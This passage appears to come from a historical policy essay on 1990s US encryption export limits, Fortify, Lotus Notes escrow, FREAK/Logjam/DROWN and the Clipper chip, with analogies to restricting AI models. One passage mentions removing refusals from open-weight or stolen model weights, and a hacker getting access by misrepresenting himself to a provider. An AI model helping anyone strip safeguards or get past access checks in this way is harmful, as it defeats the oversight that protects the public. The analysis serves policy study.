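Opponents of the limits also tried to show that foreign customers could buy strong encryption from non-American suppliers. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, began counting foreign encryption products in April 1993 and had listed 656 from 29 countries by December 1997.

The best-known count is an update of that list. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) identified 805 products from 35 countries as of May 1999. Britain had the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 products, about a fifth, used a cipher stronger than DES, the US government's 56-bit standard. The study also found 512 foreign companies that made or distributed encryption products. The researchers, from George Washington University and the research arm of Network Associates,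 a security software company, posted a call for information on specialist mailing lists and newsgroups and searched buyers' guides, trade magazines and the web. Most of the new entries came from the web search.

The total warrants caution. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned for looser export rules, paid for part of the work. The team concentrated on finding new products and rechecked only some of the old ones, so the 805 may include a few that were no longer available. The team also counted every product equally, regardless of how many customers it had.

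The products also varied in quality. The National Research Council committee found some alarming details in brochures and manuals from the earlier survey. One British product accepted a single-character key, and another company recommended one master key for a whole organisation. Trusted Information Systems had obtained copies of fewer than 10 per cent of the products on its list. But the committee had no reason to believe that specialist American products were better on average, and Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products comparable in quality.

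These weaknesses matter little to whether a determined buyer could find strong encryption outside the United States. The buyer needed only one good product, and even if most of the 167 were bad or defunct, plenty would have remained.

Two companies in the survey made money by getting around the American limits, but their products were worth buying only because ordinary browsers in Europe still had weak encryption. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, got into internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in the Netscape or Microsoft browsers. In 1998, a committee that advised the US Commerce Department credited it with half of the European market. Baltimore Technologies, based in Ireland and Britain, sold a program that rerouted web traffic from browsers limited to 40 bits through 128-bit encryption.

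### How long the weak keys lasted

From 1995, researchers and volunteers publicly showed how weak the permitted keys were by searching for them. The National Research Council committee described two searches for 40-bit keys. The first, by Damien Doligez at the French research institute INRIA, is probably the Paris search that Blaze and colleagues credited to two students. The later searches were for DES keys, in contests run by RSA. The table combines the committee's account with figures from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). The last row uses figures from EFF's *Cracking DES*.

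| Date | Key | Equipment | Time to find the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | 40-bit | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days |
| January 1996 | 40-bit | One graphics computer costing $83,000 | 8 days |
| Early 1998 | 56-bit | Tens of thousands of computers linked over the internet | 39 days |
| July 1998 | 56-bit | EFF's purpose-built machine, costing less than $250,000 | 56 hours |
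| January 1999 | 56-bit | EFF's machine and nearly 100,000 PCs | 22 hours 15 minutes |

Luck affects these times. The network of early 1998 had to try about 85 per cent of all possible keys, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Brute Force Attacks on DES*, against a quarter for EFF's machine. A fairer comparison is the time needed to try every key. EFF's machine tested 88 billion keys a second, so:

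- **40 bits:** 2^40 keys ÷ 88 billion a second ≈ 12.5 seconds.
- **56 bits:** 2^56 keys ÷ 88 billion a second ≈ 819,000 seconds, or about nine and a half days.
- **128 bits:** 2^128 keys ÷ 88 billion a second ≈ 1.2 × 10^20 years.

An average search takes half as long as a full one, or about six seconds for a 40-bit key. In Rambus' *des key search*, the machine's designers gave a slightly higher speed of 92 billion keys a second, which would cut the full 56-bit search to about nine days. The six-second figure is hypothetical, since EFF's chips could test only DES keys and most exported software used other ciphers. A similar machine built for one of those ciphers might have been somewhat faster or slower.

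EFF built the machine to rebut US officials, who had claimed that governments could not read messages encrypted with DES, or that reading one would take networks costing millions of dollars several months. Those claims were very hard to maintain after July 1998. The searches show that people who had only the exportable versions lacked important protection, because a business rival with $250,000 to spend could have read their messages. They do not show how far strong encryption had spread.

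Even these weak keys could hinder an intelligence agency. As Diffie and Landau explain, interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record, and it cannot select well among messages it cannot read. At six seconds a key, a machine as fast as EFF's could decrypt about 14,000 messages a day, which is very few for an agency that monitors international traffic. The agencies had more to fear from encryption that was on by default in everyone's software than from a few people with PGP.

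### What most people used

Export limits were fairly effective at slowing the spread of encryption. The National Research Council committee accepted that they had a "nontrivial impact in retarding the use of cryptography worldwide". It noted that very few foreign companies sold general-purpose software with encryption built in. A joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, released in January 1996, had found none. Foreign companies mostly sold separate security programs, which customers had to find, install and learn to use. American companies dominated the market for software people already had, and they needed export approval.

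The limits also weakened encryption inside the United States. Anyone in the world could download the free version of Netscape's browser, so Netscape limited it to exportable encryption. The boxed version sold in American shops supported 128-bit keys, but most Americans chose the download because it was more convenient. Microsoft planned to ship version 4 of Windows NT, its operating system for businesses, with a 40-bit encryption module everywhere. American customers could replace the module with a stronger one, but the committee expected that many would not bother.

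Companies could have made a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else. The programming would have cost relatively little, but they would also have had to market, manufacture and support two products, and about half of their sales were abroad. Diffie and Landau point out that foreign customers would also have learned they were getting the inferior version. Companies might have accepted these drawbacks if Americans had demanded better security, but few did.

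Opponents of export controls, supporters and an expert committee all say the controls affected the spread of encryption, so they probably did. Diffie and Landau call export control "remarkably effective" at reducing the use of encryption both abroad and at home. They think the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years, until computing and communications changed in the 1990s. This claim helps their case against the controls, which they opposed partly because of the damage to security at home. But the FBI, which had every reason to want encryption to spread slowly, also told the National Research Council committee that the controls "may well have slowed" sales of encryption products in the United States.

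The size of the effect is much less certain, because encryption was rare even where the law allowed it. The committee could not tell whether this was due to the controls or to a general lack of interest in security, and concluded that it was some combination of the two. Some software companies did not take encryption seriously. In 1995 a magazine reviewer with no training in cryptography tested eight popular American programs for the Macintosh and got into the protected files of four in under two hours, using ordinary programming tools. Diffie and Landau themselves blame technical difficulty and weak demand, as well as politics, for how little of the world's communication was encrypted. They wrote that the share was still "minuscule" after the rules had been relaxed in 2000.

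Export limits caused almost no delay for anyone willing to install PGP. For people who relied on their browser, the delay may have lasted several years, from the start of web commerce in the mid-1990s until the rules changed in 2000. According to the National Research Council committee, the major powers already tended to use practically unbreakable ciphers of their own.

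## Strong encryption for approved users, and what the weak versions cost

In 1996 the National Research Council committee suggested letting companies export strong encryption products to a list of approved firms. A year later the US government tried something similar, allowing foreign banks to use 128-bit encryption on their websites while most other foreign organisations were limited to 40 bits. Both kinds of website had to work with the same American browsers.

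The Commerce Department's *Encryption Exports Approved for Electronic Commerce* (1997) announced the exception for banks on 8 May 1997. Because banks were under explicit legal requirements and had consistently handed over transaction records when lawfully asked, the department did not require key recovery, a form of key escrow, in products made specifically for banking. Companies could also export general-purpose products used between banks for two years, but only after filing a commitment to develop versions with key recovery. Banks qualified largely because the authorities had another way to learn what the encrypted traffic contained.

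### How one browser served both groups

Netscape and Microsoft could not send a special browser to every customer of every approved bank. They solved the problem with a scheme that Microsoft called server-gated cryptography and Netscape called International Step-Up. The export browser contained full 128-bit encryption but used it only with websites that held a special certificate. A certificate is a small file that vouches for the identity of whoever runs a site, and a company called a certificate authority signs it. mod_ssl's *README.GlobalID*, the documentation for a free web-server add-on, describes what happened when Netscape's browser visited an approved site:

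1. The browser opened a connection and offered only a 40-bit cipher, because it did not yet know what kind of site it had reached.
2. The site's server sent its certificate.
3. The browser looked for a special mark in the certificate. It also checked its own list of certificate authorities, in which a hidden setting identified those that could issue special certificates.
4. If it found both, the browser immediately negotiated again, this time with a 128-bit cipher. Otherwise the session carried on with the weak one.

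Bank customers did not have to do anything. Netscape announced on 24 June 1997 that people who already had its current browser did not need a new copy, and Glenn (1997) forwarded the announcement to a mailing list in *Netscape, 128-bit export*. Microsoft (1997) also announced its own licence on 24 June.

The scheme vetted websites but not their visitors. A customer abroad, using the same browser, got 128-bit encryption when checking a bank balance and 40-bit encryption when writing to a charity. AI companies check the person or organisation that will use the restricted model, which demands more of users but gives the companies more information about who they are.

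### Who did the vetting

The government decided which kinds of organisation were eligible, and certificate authorities dealt with the applicants. VeriSign was at first the only commercial supplier of the special certificates. It received its licence in July 1997 after a review that involved the NSA and the FBI (Farber, 1997, *VeriSign Gets Commerce Dept OK For Issuance Of 128-Bit IDs*). Before issuing a certificate, VeriSign checked that the applicant existed, that it had the right to its domain name, and that the government had already found it eligible (InternetNews, *VeriSign To Expand Sale of 128-Bit Certificates*). Certificate authorities also signed contracts promising to supply only authorised users (Baily, *Understanding Server Gated Cryptography*). The programmer Hamrick pointed out in *Re: Thawte "SuperCerts"* (1999) that this moved the export decision from the software maker to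 the company that issued the certificates.

VeriSign benefited from this arrangement, charging $895 a year for a special certificate and $349 for an ordinary one, according to Cook (1999), in *Re: VeriSign OK'd for strong-crypto exports*. Cook worked for C2Net, which sold a competing way to get strong encryption, but his explanation of the price is plausible. Browsers came with VeriSign's special status built in, and few online shops would have asked customers to install another authority's credentials before buying anything. He also warned that the certificates expired every year, so companies that depended on them could face new government conditions. Yearly renewal gave officials some of the continuing control that an AI provider has over a hosted model.

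The eligible classes soon widened:

| Date | Who could have strong encryption |
|---|---|
| Mid-1997 | Approved banks worldwide; US companies, on servers in the United States |
| September 1998 | Banks and other financial firms in 45 countries, under simpler rules |
| December 1998 | Also insurers, health organisations and online merchants in listed countries, and foreign subsidiaries of US companies almost everywhere |
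| January 2000 | Buyers of retail products generally, after a technical review of the product |

The 45 countries had joined international agreements against money laundering or passed their own laws against it, according to American Banker's *U.S. Easing Curbs on Exports Of State-of-the-Art Encryption*. The reasoning was presumably the same as for the first banks, since such laws make it easier for the authorities to obtain financial records.

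Each new class of approved users brought more exceptions. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) let online merchants use strong encryption to sell goods, software and related services, but not for general messaging or for contact between customers. The rule excluded foreign governments and merchants that made or sold weapons. It admitted health organisations, but not foreign drug manufacturers or foreign military hospitals.

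The browser could enforce very little of this. It checked the certificate and then encrypted whatever the site and the visitor sent each other, whether an order for shoes or a private message. Officials would have had to investigate to find out how a merchant was using its 128-bit connections.

### Fortify and the lock on the user's machine

The scheme also depended on the browser to refuse strong encryption to unapproved sites, and the browser was a file on the user's own disk. By October 1997 Farrell McKay, a programmer in Australia, was giving away Fortify, a program that removed the restriction. According to *Fortify for Netscape* (McKay, 1997), the export browser's ciphers did not limit key length, but other parts of the program restricted the keys it generated to 40 bits. Fortify changed the browser in a few places so that it used 128-bit keys with any server that could handle them,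 approved or not. The altered browser's encryption was as strong as that of the version Netscape sold to Americans, and users could reverse the change at any time.

By November 1998, Fortify had caught up with Netscape's newest browsers, according to *Fortify for Netscape* (Webster, 1998). McKay also noticed that VeriSign, which sold access to strong encryption, accepted only export-strength connections on its own web server, so visitors who used only strong encryption could not connect.

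The mod_ssl documentation describes a second way round the restriction. Users could add their own certificate authority to the browser's list and give it the same hidden status as VeriSign. The browser would then treat that authority's certificates as government-approved. This suited a company's internal network, where one administrator could set up every computer. Nobody needed to forge VeriSign's signature, which would have been extremely difficult, because the browser kept its list of trusted authorities in an ordinary file on the disk.

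Users can remove a lock that runs on their own machines. Netscape had to ship both the strong ciphers, so that customers could use them with banks, and the code that decided when to use them. Anyone who controlled the computer could change that code. Better certificates or stricter vetting would not have helped, because Fortify bypassed both. Netscape could have made the program harder to alter, but only one person had to work out the change for each version, and everyone else could then download it.

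Most people never used Fortify. Cook observed that it took active effort, whereas the special certificates worked without the user noticing. The lock, like the export limits as a whole, mainly held back people who used the browser without modifying it.

### Lotus Notes and the 24 bits

IBM's subsidiary Lotus made a different bargain for Notes, its e-mail and document-sharing system for large organisations. American customers had 64-bit keys, and foreign customers wanted something better than 40. IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996) quotes Ray Ozzie, who developed Notes, saying that the company was "desperate enough" to negotiate a short-term solution. From January 1996 the export edition worked as follows:

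1. The sender's program encrypted each message with a 64-bit key.
2. It copied 24 of those bits, encrypted them so that only the NSA could read them, and attached them to the message.
3. The recipient's program checked that the attachment was there and correct. If not, it refused to open the message, as *Only NSA can listen, so that's OK* (2007) describes.

An ordinary attacker had to search 2^64 possible keys. The NSA could read 24 bits straight away and had to search only 2^40, about 16.8 million times fewer. A machine as fast as EFF's would have needed 12.5 seconds to try every remaining key for the NSA and more than six and a half years to try every key for anyone else. The 64-bit total came from a software limit rather than a security judgement. *Differential Workfactor Cryptography*, by Kaufman, who worked on Notes, explains that Lotus had licensed its encryption code from another company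 and that the code did not support longer keys.

Foreign customers who worried mainly about thieves and competitors gained a good deal from this arrangement, because an ordinary 40-bit export product would have left any attacker with the same short key search as the NSA. But their extra protection depended on the NSA keeping one secret key safe. Anyone who stole it could have cut the key search for every message from the export edition to 40 bits.

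Lotus had not hidden the arrangement. Kaufman posted a technical description to a public mailing list, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported the deal in January 1996. Yet it was front-page news in Sweden in November 1997. In *Secret Swedish E-Mail Can Be Read by the U.S.A*, Laurin and Froste (1997) wrote in the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* that Notes was less secure than most of its 400,000 to 500,000 Swedish users believed. Swedish officials had apparently not known about the NSA's 24 bits, although thousands of people in government and industry were already using the program. Lotus confirmed that it delivered 64-bit keys to all customers and had deposited 24 bits of the foreign customers' keys with the US government, according to a translation quoted in *The Swedes discover Lotus Notes has key escrow!* (1998).

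The Swedes seem to have objected to an American supplier making special provision for an American intelligence agency, and to learning about it from a newspaper. A complaint about key length would make little sense, because a 40-bit product would have made them no safer from the NSA.

### Weak modes that outlived the rules

While the export rules lasted, web servers had to accept export-grade connections or turn away most foreign browsers. That need faded quickly after January 2000. By January 2004, about 85 per cent of browsers in use had come with strong encryption by default, according to Baily. Certificate authorities were still selling special certificates at a premium, though these differed from ordinary ones "only by a few bits", as the University of Cambridge's *Server Gated Cryptography* notes. Many server operators also left the weak modes switched on.

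In 2015 and 2016, researchers published three attacks that used those leftovers to break the TLS connections of people with modern browsers. TLS is the protocol behind secure websites, and its early versions were called SSL.

**FREAK** came first, in March 2015. Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues at INRIA in Paris discovered it. An attacker who controls part of the network between a browser and a website intercepts the browser's opening request and changes it to request export-grade RSA, a public-key method. The server replies with a 512-bit key, short enough to break with rented computers. The browser should reject the key because it never requested an export-grade one, but a bug made many browsers accept it. Ars Technica reported that virtually all Android devices were vulnerable, as were iPhones and Macs.

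Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), at the University of Michigan, scanned the internet to count the servers that still offered export-grade RSA. The cryptographer Matthew Green had assumed that almost none did. He reported in *Attack of the week* (Green, 2015) that the affected sites included those of the White House and the NSA, and the FBI's page for public tips.

**Logjam** followed in May 2015, from a team that included several of the same people. It attacks Diffie-Hellman, a way for two computers to agree on a secret key over an open line. The method uses a very large prime number, which many servers can share. The team's paper, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, reports that after a week of computing on one 512-bit prime, the researchers could break individual connections that used it in about a minute each. Of the vulnerable servers, 82 per cent used the same prime. Adrian, Bhargavan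 and colleagues also found that 14.8 per cent of mail servers using one common form of encryption were vulnerable.

**DROWN**, which Nimrod Aviram, Sebastian Schinzel and colleagues published in March 2016, exploited SSLv2, a 1995 version of the protocol, and worked even if the victim's browser never used it. The attacker records about 1,000 modern connections to a server, then makes about 40,000 connections to a server that uses the same RSA key and still accepts SSLv2. By sending altered pieces of the recorded traffic and trying possible 40-bit keys against the replies, he can work out the secret for one of the recorded connections. The researchers did this in under eight hours for $440 of rented computing.

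| Attack | Vulnerable share of sites with certificates that browsers trust | Vulnerable share of the million most popular domains | Fault the attack needed besides export-grade encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | 36.7% | 9.6% | A bug in the browser |
| Logjam | 3.4% | 8.4% | A flaw in the design of TLS |
| DROWN | 22% | 25% | Flaws in SSLv2, and servers that shared keys |

These percentages measure the share of sites that an attacker could have exploited when each attack became public, not the number of victims. For FREAK, an attacker also needed a visitor with a vulnerable browser.

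The export rules explain much of FREAK, because without them servers would have had little reason to offer 512-bit keys and the browser bug would have been mostly harmless. But an up-to-date browser would have rejected the weak key if it hadn't had the bug. Darknet's *The Logjam Attack* (2015) contrasts this with Logjam, where the fault was in TLS itself. The server signed its half of the key exchange but not the choice of export mode, so even a correctly written browser could not tell that someone had tampered with its request. The Logjam team also estimated that a national government could afford the same preparatory work on a 1024-bit prime. That weakness did not come from the export rules, since many servers used primes of that length without any law requiring it.

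The export rules contributed least to DROWN, because SSLv2 had serious flaws of its own and operators should have switched it off long before. Even so, SSLv2's 40-bit ciphers made the main version of the attack practical. Another version needed less computation, taking about a minute on one PC. It relied on a bug in how the widely used OpenSSL software handled a message field that SSLv2 had only because of export-grade ciphers.

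The government created the demand for weak modes, but software makers and server operators kept them for fifteen years after the rules changed, without being required to. They did so mostly because the old settings still worked and removing them might have cut off a few customers.

### What could happen again with a hosted model

Nobody can write a Fortify for a hosted model while its weights stay on the provider's servers. Users can change the software that sends requests from their laptops, but the model and the access check run elsewhere. An open-weight model, or a hosted one whose weights someone has stolen, has the same weakness as the export browser, because users can train away its refusals. A provider could also reintroduce a milder form of that weakness by believing what users tell it about themselves, as happened with the hacker in Ethiopia.

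Limits on what approved users may use the technology for should be easier to enforce with AI than they were with encryption in 1998, when a browser could not distinguish an online order from a private message. An AI provider can read the request, even if it often misjudges the intention behind it.

Leftover weak modes are also less dangerous with hosted models. FREAK lasted because many operators had to reconfigure their own servers and many people had to update their own devices. The provider of a hosted model can withdraw an old version from everyone on the same day without anyone else's cooperation, though it may hesitate because customers build products on old versions and complain when they disappear.

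The attacker's goal is also different. Someone attacking an encrypted connection wanted to force the victim onto the weak version, while someone misusing an AI model wants access to the unrestricted one. Legitimate users can still get less than they expected, as when an older model answers a request that Fable 5's classifiers have flagged. Anthropic tells them when this happens, whereas browsers gave no warning during a FREAK attack. The notice matters to a programmer who has asked for a security review and might otherwise rely on a poorer one.

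Giving unapproved developers a weaker model could leave lasting flaws in their software. If they have to check their code with a model that blocks most security work, they will probably miss some flaws that the unrestricted model would have found. Those flaws will remain in products already shipped even after the provider relaxes its rules, much as 512-bit keys stayed in web servers. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, and developers with no AI model would miss the same flaws and more.

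Of these failures, the one over Lotus Notes could recur most easily. The NSA still had to search for 40 bits of each key, but an AI provider receives every request in readable form and may keep it for a time, as Anthropic does with Mythos. A foreign bank that asks the model to look for security holes in its systems is giving an American company a description of those holes. The bank must trust the company's staff and security, and accept whatever access US law gives the authorities. Anthropic publishes its retention period, but Lotus had also been open about the 24 bits, and most of its users in Sweden didn't learn of them for nearly two years.

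## The Clipper chip and key escrow

The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip in April 1993, intending it mainly for use inside the United States. The chip would have given the US government access to whole keys, whereas the export edition of Lotus Notes gave the NSA 24 bits of each foreign customer's key. The administration called the arrangement key escrow, after the practice of leaving a deed or money with a trusted third party.

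### The telephone that prompted it

In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600, a box that fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls to anyone with the same box. It used 56-bit DES. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Matt Blaze (2011) recalls that officials feared criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps. The officials persuaded AT&T, where Blaze then worked as a researcher, to replace DES with a new NSA cipher with key escrow. AT&T recalled the DES models, and the government agreed to buy many of the new ones.

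FBI director William Sessions described the purchase to the White House in *Clipper Encryption* (1993), two months before the public announcement. He proposed buying 9,000 units at about $1,000 each, probably with money from a Justice Department fund of forfeited assets. He also warned that anyone who obtained the list of chip keys could listen to every phone that used the chip.

Officials told the National Research Council committee that they had seen three choices: do nothing, promote weak encryption, or promote strong encryption with escrow. They chose escrow partly because they hoped a good escrowed product would reduce demand for products without it. They had no power to ban the alternatives in the United States, so the plan depended on people choosing Clipper.

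### How the police would have decrypted a call

Clipper used three kinds of key, each 80 bits long:

- **The session key** encrypted one call. The two phones agreed on a new one each time.
- **The unit key** was different in every chip and stayed the same for the chip's whole life.
- **The family key** was the same in all the chips, and law enforcement agencies would know it.

The cipher, Skipjack, had about 16.8 million (2^24) times as many possible keys as DES. The NSA kept its design secret. A few outside experts with security clearances examined it and found no significant shortcut for breaking it, but they had little time. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets standards for the government's computers, explained in *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) that if the design were public,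 anyone could build devices that used Skipjack without escrow. Keeping the secret therefore depended on how well the chip resisted reverse engineering. NIST reported estimates that a specialised laboratory would need one to four years and $1 million to $4 million to succeed.

Two escrow agents, one in the Commerce Department and one in the Treasury, would each hold one 80-bit component of every unit key. The unit key had a 1 wherever the two components differed and a 0 wherever they matched. Someone who stole one component would learn nothing about the unit key, because all 2^80 values would still be possible.

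At the start of each call, the chip sent a 128-bit message called the law enforcement access field. The message had three parts, which the chip encrypted as a single block using the family key.

| Part of the access field | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | 32 bits | Identifies the chip |
| Session key, encrypted with the unit key | 80 bits | Lets the authorities decrypt the call |
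| Checksum | 16 bits | Lets the receiving chip test whether the field is valid |

An agency with a warrant would then take these steps:

1. It tapped the line and recorded the encrypted call, including the access field.
2. It decrypted the access field with the family key and read the chip's serial number.
3. It sent the serial number and proof of its legal authority to both escrow agents.
4. Each agent released its component, and the agency combined the two into the unit key.
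5. It used the unit key to decrypt the session key.
6. It used the session key to decrypt both sides of the conversation.

The last step worked for both sides of the call because NIST had changed the draft standard to require the same session key in each direction. Otherwise the agency would have needed a court order covering both phones.

Splitting each unit key into two components protected it in storage, but the rest of the system relied heavily on people following procedures. An industry organisation pointed out to NIST that a released unit key could decrypt everything its phone had encrypted or would encrypt later. NIST replied that administrative rules would govern the use of released keys and that later chips might add technical controls. Another comment noted that the agent who entered the second component into a new chip could read the first. NIST acknowledged that the chip itself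 did not enforce two-party control.

### Blaze and the 16-bit checksum

The NSA lent Blaze a prototype of a related product, a card that plugged into a computer and encrypted files and e-mail. The card used the same cipher, Skipjack, and the same kind of access field as the phone. Blaze wanted to know what stopped someone from using Skipjack without giving the government a usable copy of the session key.

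The main safeguard was that a chip would not decrypt anything until it received a valid access field. But the receiving chip didn't have the sender's unit key, so it could not check whether the encrypted session key was correct and could only test the checksum. Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, found that this test blocked the obvious tricks of reusing a field from an earlier session or changing any single bit of the field.

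A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, however, so a random string of 128 bits has one chance in 65,536 of passing. A user could generate random strings and try each on their own card until one passed. Blaze measured about 38 milliseconds for each attempt:

- **Average number of attempts:** 2^16 = 65,536.
- **Average time:** 65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds, or about 42 minutes.
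- **With 60 cards working at once:** about 42 seconds.

An ordinary recipient's unaltered device would accept the forged field and decrypt the message normally. A wiretapper who decrypted the field would find a meaningless serial number and a useless key. Two people who both wanted to avoid escrow had an easier method, in which the sender left out the field and the recipient's card generated and accepted its own.

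The forgery was hardly a threat for telephone calls, since few callers would wait 42 minutes for a connection, but it was practical for e-mail and stored files. Blaze built a file-storage program that searched for a forged field in the background. A 32-bit checksum would have stopped him, because an average search at the same speed would have taken about five years on one card. But the access field had no spare room, and lengthening it would have meant redesigning chips and software already in production. Slowing the test to two seconds would have delayed honest users too, and someone with enough cards could have made up most of the lost time.

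NIST issued its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* in June 1994, after the *New York Times* put the story on its front page. The statement stressed that the method did not help anyone read another person's messages, which was true and which Blaze had said himself. Government researchers had known that a user could disable the access feature with "substantial time and trouble". NIST added that anyone who wanted to do so would more likely buy a device without escrow or encrypt the message with another cipher first.

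That reply defended the chip's design but weakened the case for using it. If escrow was so easy to avoid, Clipper would have caught mainly criminals who did not think to avoid it. That would still have helped the police, since many criminals are careless, but it made the plan depend even more on Clipper becoming the encryption that most people had. Sessions had told the White House that the procedures needed to be flawless and to "create a strong perception" of being so, and the front-page story probably damaged that perception.

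### A hostile reception and few buyers

NIST received 320 comments on the draft standard, from 22 government bodies, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals. Nearly all of the 298 responses from industry organisations and individuals opposed it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had collected 225 of the 298 by e-mail, and more than 80 per cent of the 298 repeated its arguments, so the total reflects a successful campaign more than public opinion.

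The industry comments are harder to dismiss. Nineteen of the 22 organisations, along with seven federal bodies, complained that the government had not published details of the escrow system. Officials had not yet named the escrow agents when the comment period opened, and a member of NIST's advisory board called the notice "content-free". Fifteen industry organisations objected to the cipher being secret.

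Five industry organisations and 200 individuals wanted a guarantee that Clipper was not a first step towards banning other encryption. NIST replied that use of the standard was voluntary and that the administration had promised not to propose such a ban. To commenters who doubted that criminals would use the chip, it said only that the administration wanted to make strong encryption widely available and affordable. On privacy, it answered that the escrow agents would release keys only when the law authorised a wiretap. Many critics accepted that this was the intention but did not trust the government to hold the keys.

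A poll of 1,000 Americans by Yankelovich Partners for *Time* and CNN is better evidence of what the public thought (Time, 1994). Two-thirds thought it more important to protect the privacy of phone calls than to preserve police wiretaps, and 80 per cent opposed Clipper after the interviewers told them about it. Most people had probably never heard of the chip before, so the second figure may depend a good deal on the interviewers' wording, which *Time* did not print.

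AT&T's secure telephones sold poorly. By early 1996, the company had sold 10,000 to 15,000 units across four versions, only two of which contained a Clipper chip. The National Research Council committee found that US government customers had bought most of the units of the version with Clipper alone. If the FBI carried out its plan for 9,000 units in full, the government accounted for more than half of all sales. According to Blaze's caption to the photograph *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, most of the government's units sat unopened in storage for over ten years. No other company brought a complete Clipper product to market.

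Escrow also had costs that would fall little if sales were low. NIST expected to spend $14 million setting up the system and $16 million a year running it. Spread over even 15,000 phones, the annual cost would have been more than $1,000 a phone, about the price of the phone itself. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the escrow agents were also to hold keys for the computer cards, and the NSA had invited bids to supply 750,000 of those.

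Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even with a better checksum. By the 1990s, encryption in software cost almost nothing to add, but the government was asking customers to pay extra for a special chip with an escrow feature that helped only the police. Escrow required a chip because software was too easy to alter, as NIST acknowledged.

### Export permission in return for key recovery

The government's next proposals dealt with some of these complaints. In 1995 it offered to let companies export software with 64-bit keys as easily as software with 40-bit keys if the keys were in escrow. It no longer required a special chip or secret cipher, and private firms could act as escrow agents.

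NIST's draft conditions of November 1995 were still demanding. The main ones were:

- The encryption must not work until the user had deposited a key.
- The US government must certify the escrow agent, or a foreign government must do so under an agreement with the United States.
- Each message must identify the agent and carry enough information to find the key.
- The product must not exchange encrypted messages with a copy whose escrow feature someone had disabled.
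- Keys must be no longer than 64 bits, and users must not be able to strengthen them by encrypting several times.

The fourth condition was meant to prevent what Blaze had done with his card. The last condition would have kept even escrowed products below the 75-bit minimum that independent experts soon recommended, so foreign customers would have let a custodian hold their keys and still lacked adequate encryption.

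Officials later spoke of "key recovery" instead of escrow and offered better export treatment to companies that promised to build it into future products, as in the 1997 rules for banks. In its rules, the Commerce Department anticipated a worldwide system of recovery agents, each required to answer an official request within two hours at any time of day. The British government moved to link key recovery to the licensing of certificate authorities.

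Some companies wanted a way to recover keys in case an employee lost one or left the firm while important files were still encrypted, and by 1996 several firms were selling products that did this. Officials argued that one system could serve both businesses and the police. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997) compared the needs of the two groups and found little overlap.

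| | A business recovering its own files | The government's requirements |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Stored files | Files, calls and messages in transit |
| Who can recover the key | A few people in the firm | An agent separate from the user |
| Whether the user knows | Usually, and often makes the request | No |
| How quickly | When convenient | Within two hours, day or night |
| How widely people must adopt it | Where it is useful | For almost all encryption |

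A business has almost no reason to store the key to a phone call, because if the key fails, the callers notice at once and start again. For files, a firm can keep a spare key in a bank's safe-deposit box, which is cheap and secure but could not meet a two-hour deadline at night. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues wrote in the second edition of *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third Party Encryption* (1998) that nobody had yet produced a design that satisfied both the government and the people who used encryption.

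### The technical case against key recovery

The eleven people behind the 1997 report included several of the best-known cryptographers of the time, among them Ronald Rivest, Whitfield Diffie and Blaze. They deliberately left aside whether the government ought to have access and asked what such access would do to security. Their main argument did not depend on the details of any one system:

1. To meet the government's requirements, someone other than the user must keep secrets that can decrypt the user's messages.
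2. Those secrets must remain available for a long time, and the custodian must be able to use them quickly and without telling the user.
3. A thief or a corrupt employee who reaches the custodian's secrets can therefore read messages that would otherwise have been safe, and the user is unlikely to notice.
4. The more people a custodian serves, the more its secrets are worth stealing.

The conclusion was that key recovery makes encryption less secure. Careful design can lower the risk but cannot remove it while meeting the requirements.

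Abelson and colleagues accepted that splitting the keys, as Clipper did, reduces the danger, but they estimated that it at least doubles the agents' costs. A key is also still vulnerable when someone puts its parts together to decrypt a message.

A less obvious loss was forward secrecy. Two phones can create a key for a single call and destroy it when the call ends. After that, nobody can decrypt a recording of the call, even if they seize both phones. Key recovery removes this protection, because someone must keep the means of decrypting old calls in case the police ask. A break-in at the custodian could then expose years of conversations.

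Scale made key escrow harder to run. More than 17,000 police and other law enforcement agencies in the United States might ask for keys, and a recovery agent would have two hours to check that a request came from a real officer with a valid court order. Forged papers could fool the agent. If the agent accepted electronic signatures instead, someone who had stolen an officer's signing key could use it to request many other people's keys. Abelson and colleagues thought the full system could cost many billions of dollars.

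These were predictions about a system nobody had built. The report could give no figure for how often custodians would lose keys, and small recovery systems inside companies already worked. Its best evidence was Clipper. The NSA, perhaps the world's most skilled cipher designer, had still left a serious flaw in the chip's access field.

According to Abelson and colleagues, nobody had published a substantive technical reply to their report by mid-1998. They answered three criticisms without naming the critics. The first was that they had assumed a single central system. They replied that the risks came from the government's requirements and applied equally to many small agents. The second was that companies were already building key recovery products. They replied that those products served narrow purposes and did not show that a system for nearly everyone would be safe. The third was that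 the benefits outweighed the costs. They left that for policymakers to judge but thought that supporters of key recovery should have to prove it.

Later figures suggest that the benefits of key escrow might have been small. According to the annual US wiretap report that Blaze cited in 2011, investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 cases, and it never prevented them from recovering evidence. Blaze thinks police had learned to get unencrypted messages from suspects' computers. The figures do not cover intelligence work or seized disks, and police may not have sought wiretaps they expected to be useless. Still, the figures show that the collapse of ordinary wiretapping that officials feared in 1993 had not happened by then.

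### Where AI has something like escrow

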